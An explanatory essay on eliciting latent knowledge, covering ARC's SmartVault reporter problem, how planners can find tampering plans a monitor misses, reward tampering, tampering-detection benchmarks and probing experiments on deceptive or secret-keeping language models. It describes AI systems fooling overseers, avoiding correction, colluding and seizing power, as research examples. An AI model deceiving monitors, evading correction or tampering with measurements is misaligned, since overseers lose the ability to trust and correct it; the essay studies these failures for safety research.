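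Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed **a sequence of reporters**. Developers would train predictors M₁, M₂, … M_N, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter R₁, R₂, … R_N for each. They would penalise the difference between R_k and R_(k+1), rather than the complexity of the last reporter. For a very simple predictor, translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions, so R₁ would be honest. Switching from translation to simulation always incurs a certain penalty. If the steps are small enough, updating the translator should always incur a smaller one. Many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, because they expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest if each update is small. Of all the prize proposals, this one is the most relevant to a predictor that keeps learning after deployment.

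The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, entirely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that has always tracked gliders might begin to track individual cells as well, and average the two forecasts. The new method has little weight at first, so the predictor as a whole changes smoothly, but the translator has to change abruptly because it needs a complete translation for cells, which hardly improves its answers yet. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and not about the rest, depending on how the predictor represents it.

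One hope is that a predictor at an intermediate stage, using both methods, might need to convert gliders into cells for its own purposes, and the reporter could reuse that conversion. The Alignment Research Center replied that it is already concerned with cases where translating into human concepts is more complicated than either method of prediction. It finds it easy to also assume that, in these cases, the predictor would gain less from learning a conversion than from putting the same capacity into the new method, until it no longer needed the old one.

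Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, and whether that holds for real networks is an empirical question. Some entrants had suggested training several reporters and requiring them to agree, which doesn't help if they are all human simulators. For anyone who had to deploy a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues at ARC recommended a less ambitious approach. They would also train several reporters, using different data and regularizers, but would reject a plan if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong on new episodes probably does so by saying what a human would have said, so even a single report of tampering should be taken seriously. This approach requires only one honest reporter, but it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

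### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens published the theorems introduced in the previous section. Their setting makes it easier to see which of these strategies the theorems threaten. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rain and wind. In the causal influence diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the readings it affects, but none runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers don't measure sunshine and so can't reward answers according to it. In this setting, a training strategy consists of the reward, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one.

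The main proof is short. Take two reward functions for a question about a hidden fact Y:

U = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y, given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if the answer is what the evaluator believes, and 0 otherwise.

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is best under U and Ũ. An agent that does as well as possible under Ũ in every environment therefore gets a perfect score under U throughout training, and the training data can't rule it out. But the evaluator is wrong in some environment outside training, and there the agent repeats the mistake. So a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect training scores may produce this agent.

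The theorem follows largely from how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore means that developers who have no reason to expect an honest agent have no guarantee of getting one. It also implies that perfect scores in training can't be that reason, however careful the evaluators are.

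Most of the assumptions make the developers' task easier. The agent shares the developers' variables and never misperceives what it observes, and every question refers unambiguously to one variable. Under some further conditions, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so rewarding true answers in training also rewards honest ones. The remaining risk is how the agent behaves outside training.

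The companion theorem, about evaluators who make mistakes in training, also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything else on which its reward depends. This condition holds for a reporter that answers questions about recorded episodes, but not obviously for one whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out. If the evaluator's errors are random noise, which the agent can't learn to predict, answering honestly may still be the agent's best policy.

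Methods that inspect a network's internals fall outside the main result because the formalism defines an agent only by its behaviour in every environment, not by how it computes its answers. A penalty on complexity or on downstream variables uses this missing information. If developers could show that the penalty favours the honest agent, their strategy would no longer be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods, which study what happens inside a network, as a topic for future work.

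Such methods may not succeed. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could simply check that neuron. Christiano and colleagues expect difficulty when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals. Researchers then have to choose between many possible interpretations, some of which may simulate what a human would believe. To choose well, they need consistency checks and penalties like the ones above. A full definition of these would be a plausible solution to ELK, whether developers used it to train a reporter or to automate interpretability.

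### Reasons for consistency

ARC's favourite approach at the time of the report was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will very probably still be there after eleven. Both reporters give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because of the predictor, which might have one neuron for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit because it has searched for a story that a human would find coherent. If training could take account of this difference, it could separate the reporters even where their answers are identical. It would also detect a reporter that had found some clever way to pass the consistency checks, because the explanation for that reporter's consistency would lie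 in its reasoning about the checks.

Christiano and colleagues think of a reason roughly as a way of verifying that the reporter's answers are consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check the answers. The connection between the two neurons provides a much shorter reason. Training could search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer reasons that are short or that depend on facts about the predictor.

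A more principled version tests a hypothesis H, that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and the reporter matches the corresponding parts correctly. It compares how likely one would be to find the given reason under H and for a reporter chosen at random:

P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter).

If this ratio is large enough to outweigh how improbable H was to begin with, the reporter is probably honest. The ratio should stay low for the human simulator, because a built-in search for coherent stories would produce consistent answers whether or not H was true.

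All of this depends on a definition of "reason", which ARC didn't have. It described the approach as "pretty vague" and expected to run into old philosophical problems. Christiano nevertheless gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

ARC later developed the idea in its work on heuristic arguments, an attempt to define formally what it means to explain a network's behaviour without proving anything about it. A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, and new considerations can overturn it. One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which developers would find an explanation of how a model behaves on episodes they trust, then flag any new episode in which the same behaviour arises for a different reason. For example, in trusted episodes the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen because it represents a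 diamond on the pedestal. If a plan freezes the camera, the predictor forecasts the same picture for another reason. The owner could reject the plan on those grounds, without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

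## What happens when the planner relies on the reporter

A reporter's errors are riskier for the SmartVault's planner than for a person who asks about one plan, because the planner checks every plan it considers before picking one. If the reporter is wrong about only a few plans, and those plans produce the best-looking footage, the planner will pick one of them. The reporter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the vault carries out.

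Christiano and colleagues mention this in a footnote to their example of the careful robber, who alters the camera before deciding whether to steal. They point out that the vault itself might tamper in this way, because this may be the only kind of tampering that makes a bad reporter answer that the diamond is still in the room.

### A veto, a penalty or a reward

Let ρ(a) be the probability of tampering that the reporter gives for plan a. Developers can use this number in three ways:

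- **Veto:** the planner picks the plan with the highest expected rating E[ r(y) ] among those with ρ(a) below a limit τ.
- **Penalty:** the planner picks the plan with the highest value of E[ r(y) ] − μ · ρ(a), where μ sets how much suspicion costs.
- **Reward:** the agent acts, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high rating and a low ρ.

With a penalty, the planner may still choose a suspicious plan if it is likely enough to produce a good picture. In the earlier example, the best real defence produced a good picture 90% of the time, and freezing the camera did so 99% of the time. If μ is 1 and ρ is 0 for the real defence, the planner will freeze the camera once ρ for that plan falls below 0.09, while a veto with τ at 0.01 would still reject a plan with ρ just below 0.09. A larger μ lowers the penalty's threshold. But a penalty also makes the planner prefer the least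 suspicious of several equally good-looking plans, whereas a veto treats all the plans that pass it alike. That preference can mislead the planner, because some plans may look innocent only because the reporter is mistaken.

ARC imagines an AI called Cakey that learns by baking cakes, which people score from 1 to 10, and that eventually seizes power to force everyone to score its cakes as 10s. In the long term, ARC hopes to avoid this by training a reward model on scores that people give with the help of honest answers. An agent could learn from the reward model directly, or a planner could search for actions that the reward model scores highly.

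The reporter's mistakes affect these two options differently. Suppose the reporter misses one tampering plan in a thousand, with no pattern that the agent could learn. An agent that tampers out of habit is then caught 999 times in 1,000, so training teaches it to stop. A planner that consults the reporter before acting can try plan after plan until it finds one that the reporter misses. Unpredictable mistakes are therefore fairly harmless in a reward but dangerous in a large search. But if the reporter always misses one particular trick, the trained agent can learn that trick too. Training a system against a monitor of its internals can teach it to evade the monitor.

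### One miss in a thousand

Suppose the planner considers 1,000,000 plans, and 10,000 of them (1%) tamper with the camera. The reporter misses one tampering plan in 1,000, so it rejects 9,990 of them and lets 10 through. If tampering plans look better on camera than any plan that leaves the camera alone, the planner executes one of those 10, even though the reporter caught 99.9% of the tampering plans.

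The planner tampers because it always picks the best-looking plan. If the reporter passes all the honest plans and the 10 tampering ones, 990,010 plans remain, and a planner that picked one at random would tamper about once in 99,000 tries. Suppose instead that it picked at random among the plans that look good enough, and that these included 1,000 honest plans and the 10 tampering ones. It would then tamper about 1% of the time, but it would have to accept somewhat worse plans.

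For N plans, a tampering share t and a miss rate m, the expected number of tampering plans that get through is N · t · m. If the misses are independent of one another, then

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (1 − m)^(N·t) ≈ 1 − e^(−N·t·m).

With t at 1%, this gives:

| Plans searched | Miss rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
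| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% | 63% |

To keep the risk constant, developers have to reduce the reporter's miss rate in proportion to the size of the search. If the planner searches a hundred times as many plans, the miss rate has to fall to a hundredth of what it was. Such low rates are also hard to measure, since developers would need millions of tampering plans with known answers to confirm a miss rate of one in a million.

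These figures are for the case where every tampering plan looks better on camera than every honest one. If only one tampering plan in twenty does, the expected number of dangerous misses in the million-plan search falls from 10 to 0.5, and the risk falls to about 39%. But that lower risk holds only if the reporter's misses are unrelated to how good the footage looks. A human simulator misses the plans that would fool a person, which are the ones with the most convincing footage. It might catch 9,990 clumsy attempts and miss 10 perfect ones. Its miss rate would still be one in a thousand, but the planner would rank all 10 missed plans above any honest plan.

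Misses can also come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 tampering plans consist of 100 tricks with 100 variations each, and the reporter either catches all the variations of a trick or misses them all. With the same average miss rate, the chance that it misses at least one trick is only about 10%. Searching more variations of the same tricks doesn't raise this chance, but finding new tricks does. If the reporter misses a trick, all 100 variations get through, and the planner can use the trick every time a robber comes.

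A million consultations also take time, so developers may want a faster approximation of the check. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, suggest training the predictor to forecast what a careful oversight process would conclude, which might make it practical to check every action in advance. Errors in this forecast would add to those of the oversight process. Roger and colleagues also warn that a detector adds little safety if it tends to fail when the AI attempts something catastrophic, for example because the predictor and the agent collude.

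### What more reporters add

ARC's practical recommendation was to train several reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. If two reporters each miss one tampering plan in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same plan only one time in a million. In the million-plan search, the risk falls from near certainty to about 1%. A third independent reporter would reduce it to about one in 100,000.

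Reporters that learned from similar data are unlikely to be independent. What matters is how often the second reporter also misses a plan that the first has missed:

| Share of the first reporter's misses that the second also misses | Tampering plans that pass both | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 5 | over 99% |
| 100% | 10 | over 99.99% |

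A second reporter makes little difference unless it catches nearly everything the first one misses. Adding more reporters doesn't help if they are all human simulators that model the same person.

Christiano and colleagues don't rely on independence, since a single honest reporter is enough. To make one more likely, they would vary the network architecture, optimisation algorithm, data and regularizers. They would train some reporters on very cautious labels and others on labels for the hardest cases people can manage. Where possible, they would also withhold some of this data from the predictor, so that it can't predict with certainty what the human evaluators can notice.

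They would also like to test the methods by training reporters on deliberately weakened data and checking them against overseers who know more than that data contains. This could reveal when a method produces human simulators, at least when somebody knows the truth. Without an ensemble, they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

Each extra reporter adds false alarms. If ten reporters each wrongly reject 1% of honest plans, independently of one another, together they reject almost 10%. A planner with 990,000 honest plans can tolerate this if the rejections are spread evenly. But the best defence against a sophisticated robber may be complicated and unusual, and so more likely than most plans to be wrongly rejected.

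### Planners that have learned something themselves

So far the planner has been a brute-force search. It could instead learn a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation, or a policy, which proposes actions. Christiano and colleagues would then want to elicit knowledge from these models too.

Suppose the planner predicts only the next five minutes and relies on a value function for everything after that. In past episodes, the camera tended to show a diamond whenever the vault had gained control of the camera's software, so the value function gives a high score to any situation where the vault has this control. The planner picks a plan that gains control within five minutes. The reporter truthfully answers that the camera will still be working normally at the end of that time. Tampering usually follows, but if any part of the system represents it,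 that part is the value function, and the reporter reads only the predictor.

The 1% share of tampering plans applied to an indiscriminate search. A policy that has learned which plans pass the reporter and earn high ratings may propose far more of the tampering plans that the reporter misses, so a few of its proposals can be as risky as a large indiscriminate search.

ARC also remarks that its brute-force planner is an example of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the parameters of the reward function installed at that time, and k the present. Then, summing over future times t,

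standard agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

current-RF agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

The standard agent can gain by changing its future reward function to one that is easier to satisfy. The current-RF agent evaluates every simulated future with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from the change.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object. A standard agent does best by making both objects give reward and collecting both. A current-RF agent leaves the tiles alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it expects its later actions to follow whatever function is installed by then,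 it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

These results rest on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. For the SmartVault, the results suggest that the planner gains nothing from a plan that would hack the rating model next week, because the current rating model scores the predicted video. The same applies to a plan that would replace the reporter after the current reporter has approved the plan. But an agent that plans in stages might have a reason to stop its owner from correcting a faulty reporter, just as the agent in the grid world avoids the user.

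A learned value function can determine which way the agent plans without anyone choosing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns values from the actions the agent later takes, may naturally take future changes of reward into account. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may naturally ignore them.

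Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent the tampering that ELK is about. Freezing the camera leaves the rating model intact but gives it false information. Everitt and colleagues call this "RF-input tampering" and treat it as a separate problem with its own remedies.

### A benchmark for tampering detectors

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the SmartVault problem into an experiment. They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. Every measurement is positive in both a "real positive" and a "fake positive", but the outcome occurred only in the real one. A detector has to tell the two apart after training on a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where the fake positives are not labelled.

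The collection closest to ARC's example consists of short Python programs. A vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a robber and a protector run commands on it. The three measurements are the maximum shine of the contents, their maximum hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description.

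Before training the detectors, Roger and colleagues used the AUROC to check how well language models could predict the measurements. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random example with all measurements positive higher than a random example with at least one negative. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | Training examples | Fake positives | Prediction AUROC |
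|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Properties of the vault's contents | 25,000 | 8% | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An auditor's findings about an AI's profits | 3,825 | 13% | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Signs that a rewriting rule was applied | 5,313 | 2% | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.80 |

The models were small even for the time, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of the detectors were probes, small models that read a fact from a network's internal activations. One probe learned to recognise untrusted examples in which the measurements disagreed with one another. The idea was that failed tampering leaves evidence, and that a predictor might represent successful tampering in a similar way.

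Some detectors beat simple baselines on the first three datasets, but none did on function correctness. It is less clear how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. For the diamond dataset, the paper states in its results section that no technique came close, but in a summary table that four did. The probe for disagreeing measurements did best on the stories, though far from perfectly. Probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance on the same stories, and tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real successes.

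Looking for evidence of tampering can cause false alarms in a vault. If a robber tries to hack the camera and the vault stops him, the episode contains signs of attempted tampering even though the diamond is safe and the footage is accurate. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish this from a successful attack. They also expect an agent trained to avoid signs of tampering to produce few botched attempts, leaving the detector with few examples to learn from. People could make such examples by hand, since tampering with only some of the measurements is easier than tampering with all of them.

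The benchmark used fixed examples and didn't include a search for plans that the detectors would miss, which Roger and colleagues left to future work. Their detector score, the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones, doesn't measure how a detector would perform in such a search either, because it compares random pairs while a planner picks the extreme case. A detector could rate 999 fakes in every 1,000 as more suspicious than any real success, and the remaining one as less suspicious than all of them. It would have an AUROC of 0.999, but in a search with 10,000 tampering plans it would let 10 through.

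## What changed when the problem moved to language models

Most experiments on eliciting latent knowledge have used language models, which predict text, rather than agents that plan by predicting camera footage. This changes what the predictor predicts, and therefore what a reporter might be able to extract from it. Question answering was already part of the problem, since Christiano was working on it before he and his colleagues described the vault scenario.

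### Question answering before the vault

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano imagined a model that receives a few days of video and answers questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Developers train it on video up to a certain moment, with answers from people about what happened next. The system has a world model but no planner, and it doesn't output footage. It contains two candidate ways of answering: the "intended" model, which translates the world model into natural language, and the "instrumental" model, which predicts what the human labellers would say. If the world model predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice without the labellers noticing, only the intended model mentions it. In the ARC report, these became the direct translator and the human simulator.

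Christiano worried that the instrumental model would be simpler. A world model that predicts people already has to contain their use of language, so a separate translation specifies language a second time. In his example, the world model takes a trillion bits to describe, the honest answering head takes 10,000 and the simulating head takes 1,000. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the simulating head by 9,000 bits.

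He proposed training both heads on one world model and requiring them to agree on the training questions:

stage one, half the world model and both heads: N/2 + 11,000 bits

stage two, the rest of the world model, given that the heads agree: N/2 − 10,000 bits

total: N + 1,000 bits.

If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would use language correctly on the training questions, then knowing in stage two that the heads agree saves 10,000 bits. The two-headed model then takes as many bits to specify as the simulator alone. This only removes the disadvantage, so Christiano would then add harder questions with more careful labels to favour honesty. He thought the details were unlikely to hold up. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, described numerous problems and ways to patch some of them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

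Another follow-up, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, defines the answer of an idealised human who has made the observations ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

where s is a possible course of events and O(s) is what the human would observe if it happened. This is the human simulator's rule again. The function Answer gives words their meaning within the human's model of the world, and the difficulty starts when the AI's model is built from something else. In all this work, language appears only in the questions and answers, while the world model learns from video.

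### From predicting a camera to predicting text

| | SmartVault | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Later footage, given earlier footage and actions | The next piece of text, given the text so far |
| Where human answers enter | In the reporter's training labels | In the text the model learns to predict |
| How it acts | A separate planner picks a plan | It produces text |
| Whose beliefs might replace the truth | The human overseer's | Those of any writer or character |

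A predictor of camera footage usually has to keep track of the diamond, because the image depends on what is in front of the camera, but a sentence about the diamond depends on what its writer believed. An Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates the difference with the question of what happens if you break a mirror. A weaker language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. If then asked whether that is true, the stronger model may well say it is just a superstition. Both replies are good predictions of how such a text would continue. The essay adds that asking for the truth isn't a reliable fix, because people mostly say "tell me the truth" when they suspect a lie.

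This affects what a language model is likely to know. By ARC's fifth test, a predictor knows a fact only if the fact matters for its predictions. An undiscovered fact can't influence what people write about it, but it can influence other text. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A language model trained a few years earlier on tables of Uranus's positions could have predicted them better by representing a planet that no text mentioned, but this would not have helped it predict ordinary conversations about the planets.

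The human simulator is also much more readily available in a language model, because training on human text teaches the model to predict human answers before anyone attaches a reporter to it. In the vault example, the reporter has to build a model of human reasoning or reuse the predictor's.

A language model has no separate planner, so there is no list of plans for a reporter to veto unless developers generate many outputs and keep the best. The pressure to deceive comes from training instead, because if people reward answers that look right, the model can learn to produce convincing answers directly. Any planning happens in the same network that holds the model's knowledge, or in text the model writes along the way, so there is no obvious single place for a reporter to look.

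Finally, a language model has to predict text written by many people. Representing what a superstitious writer believes helps it continue that writer's text. The network may therefore contain several internally consistent sets of beliefs, and a reporter has to distinguish the model's own conclusions from the beliefs of the character in the current text. In the SmartVault, the reporter only has to distinguish the predictor's beliefs from the overseer's.

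### The hard case and its stand-ins

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asked whether systems trained to answer honestly where people can check their answers will also answer honestly where people can't, and called for experiments. Such experiments are difficult to score.

Friedl and colleagues define "latent" relative to whoever asks the question. For example, Neptune's position was latent for everyone until Galle pointed his telescope at it. Most experiments make a fact latent for a probe or an auditor, while the experimenters know it and use it to grade the result. These experiments stand in for the hard case, in which nobody could have supplied the answer. They can show that a method fails, or that it works when the information is present in a form people already understand, but not that it would translate a concept people lack.

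The Neptune example suggests one way to get closer. Experimenters could record a reporter's answer while nobody can check it, then score it once someone has built the instrument needed to do so. This would still leave out questions that never become checkable, and none of the experiments below works this way.

### Looking for truth without labels

If people can't supply correct labels, one option is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in a network's activations that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

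1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This should remove the difference that comes merely from the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.

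The probe minimises, averaged over all questions,

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so for the evaluation, Burns and colleagues took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which uses a little information about the correct answers.

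They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had already been trained on most of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular words. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were.

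To imitate an untrustworthy model, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seems to meet the goal of ELK, which is to get a correct reading from a model that gives wrong answers. But they note in a footnote that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model. They also acknowledge that they didn't test a model that was actively lying.

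*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* describes ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and its own work as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. Its experiments used questions with known answers, so they didn't test the hard case, in which no human knows the answer. Its method, CCS, was meant for that case too, since it doesn't need human answers. The argument for CCS is that few features other than truth are consistent in the way it requires, with a statement and its negation getting probabilities that add up to 1. ARC's human simulator is an obvious exception. A person who believes that the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it isn't, so a probe that reads the model's representation of this person's beliefs satisfies the CCS loss perfectly.

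### Salient features instead of knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something stronger. Take any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, whether or not it has anything to do with truth, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

Every such feature gets the best possible score, so the loss can't distinguish knowledge from the other features. The theorem doesn't show that training will find an arbitrary feature, or that a linear probe could express it. The feature CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts.

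In the crudest test, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied several unsupervised methods to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. Simple clustering methods and many of the CCS probes instead separated the reviews by the added word. Some probes did this perfectly and others didn't, although they differed only in their random starting values.

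A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the tone of the review. This could mean that the probes detect the beliefs of a simulated person, but Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only detect whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion.

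The third test avoids that explanation, because Alice doesn't give her opinion on the final example. She classifies texts by topic and always mislabels the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On these texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while performing well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly gave the right answer, so the effect is real but less general than when Alice states her opinion.

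On questions that invite common misconceptions, even a harmless instruction to interpret each question literally improved the results, especially for the clustering methods. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction shouldn't matter if these methods simply extract the model's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that training on text by people with many different beliefs rewards a model for representing many sets of beliefs. They therefore disagree with one defence of CCS, which is that a network contains only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to the method's third step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question. CCS then relies on the second most prominent difference being the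 one people want.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the information was in the network. The unsupervised methods failed to single it out. Although these experiments didn't test the hard case either, the objection is stronger there, because nobody could notice that a probe had found Alice's opinion. With unsupervised methods in doubt, the alternative was to use labels where people have them and test how far the probe generalises.

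### Models trained to be wrong on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models that answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic mistakes if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 quirky models by training each of eight base models on each of twelve datasets.

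This design separates two things a probe might learn. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained there could learn to read either one. In Bob's contexts, they differ. The most demanding test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as

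share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where each term is an AUROC for telling true examples from false ones. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels, and averaged 0.53. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and averaged 0.87.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained on labelled contrast pairs | 75% |
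| Trained on labelled single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, using Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, using all questions | 15% |

The two labelled probes use logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. The best probe reached an AUROC of just under 0.8, far better than the model's own answers but well short of reliable. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, this probe recovered 89% of the gap. CCS did worst when it learned from everything at once, without a trusted set of easy questions, even though its inventors intended it to be used without one.

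Probes that read the middle layers usually generalised better than those that read the last layers. The correct answer seems to be present in the middle layers even when the model gives Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned the typical probe readings across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged examples that differed from them. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Some of that may come from easily detected effects of the name "Bob", and a network that had been fooling people on its own would carry no such marker.

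Mallen and colleagues say they avoided questions that experts can't answer because they would have had no true answers to measure progress against. Their hard questions are hard only by some measure within a dataset, such as the size of the numbers in a sum, and the experimenters know the answers. They had also trained each model on correct answers in Alice's contexts, so the knowledge they later recovered was already in human terms. The experiment tests whether a probe follows the truth or the output when the two differ, but it doesn't test ontology identification.

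### Secrets planted in the model

Experiments in 2025 used models trained to keep a secret, rather than just to give wrong answers on cue. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word appeared neither in the prompt nor in the training data, so the model had to hold it internally.

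Cywiński and colleagues tried to recover the word both from the model's behaviour and from its activations. One of the internal methods, the logit lens, treats the activations of an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and checks which words they make most likely. Another uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The behavioural and internal methods were both effective. That is encouraging for auditors, but it also means that recovering this secret didn't require access to the model's internals.

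*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the range of secrets beyond a secret word to include the user's gender and an additional instruction hidden in an encoded string. Some of its test prompts are direct questions, such as which gender the model has on file for the user, and others imitate an administrator's command to reveal the secret. These tests come closer to the case of an uncooperative model than the tests on quirky models do.

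But the developers chose each secret, and a person can state it in a word or a sentence. An auditor who finds the word knows the secret in the same sense the model does. In the vault example, the predictor might instead represent an attack on the camera for which people have no concept. A method could recover every planted word and still fail to reveal that attack. These experiments are therefore stand-ins for the original problem, and they reproduce the concealment more realistically than the knowledge being concealed.

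### Reporters that answer in words

A probe reads one fact, whereas ARC's reporter takes any question in human language. Some recent systems work like the reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two earlier projects, LatentQA by Pan and colleagues and Activation Oracles by Karvonen and colleagues, which train a decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method instead trains a second persona inside the model, so that the persona can draw on the model's internal states directly.

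One worry about ARC's agent is that a reporter attached only to the predictor has no access to a separate planner's knowledge. The persona's wide access would address this. But a persona is also a character, and a language model can represent what a character would say even if that isn't what the model has worked out.

The human simulator problem recurs with external decoders, because somebody has to supply the right answers to the training questions. If people can find those answers in the text that the first model was reading, a decoder could reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as a person would. On such questions, it would score as well as a decoder that reports the model's own conclusions. Scoring either approach also requires questions whose answers the experimenters know, so a high score doesn't show that the approach works on questions they can't answer.

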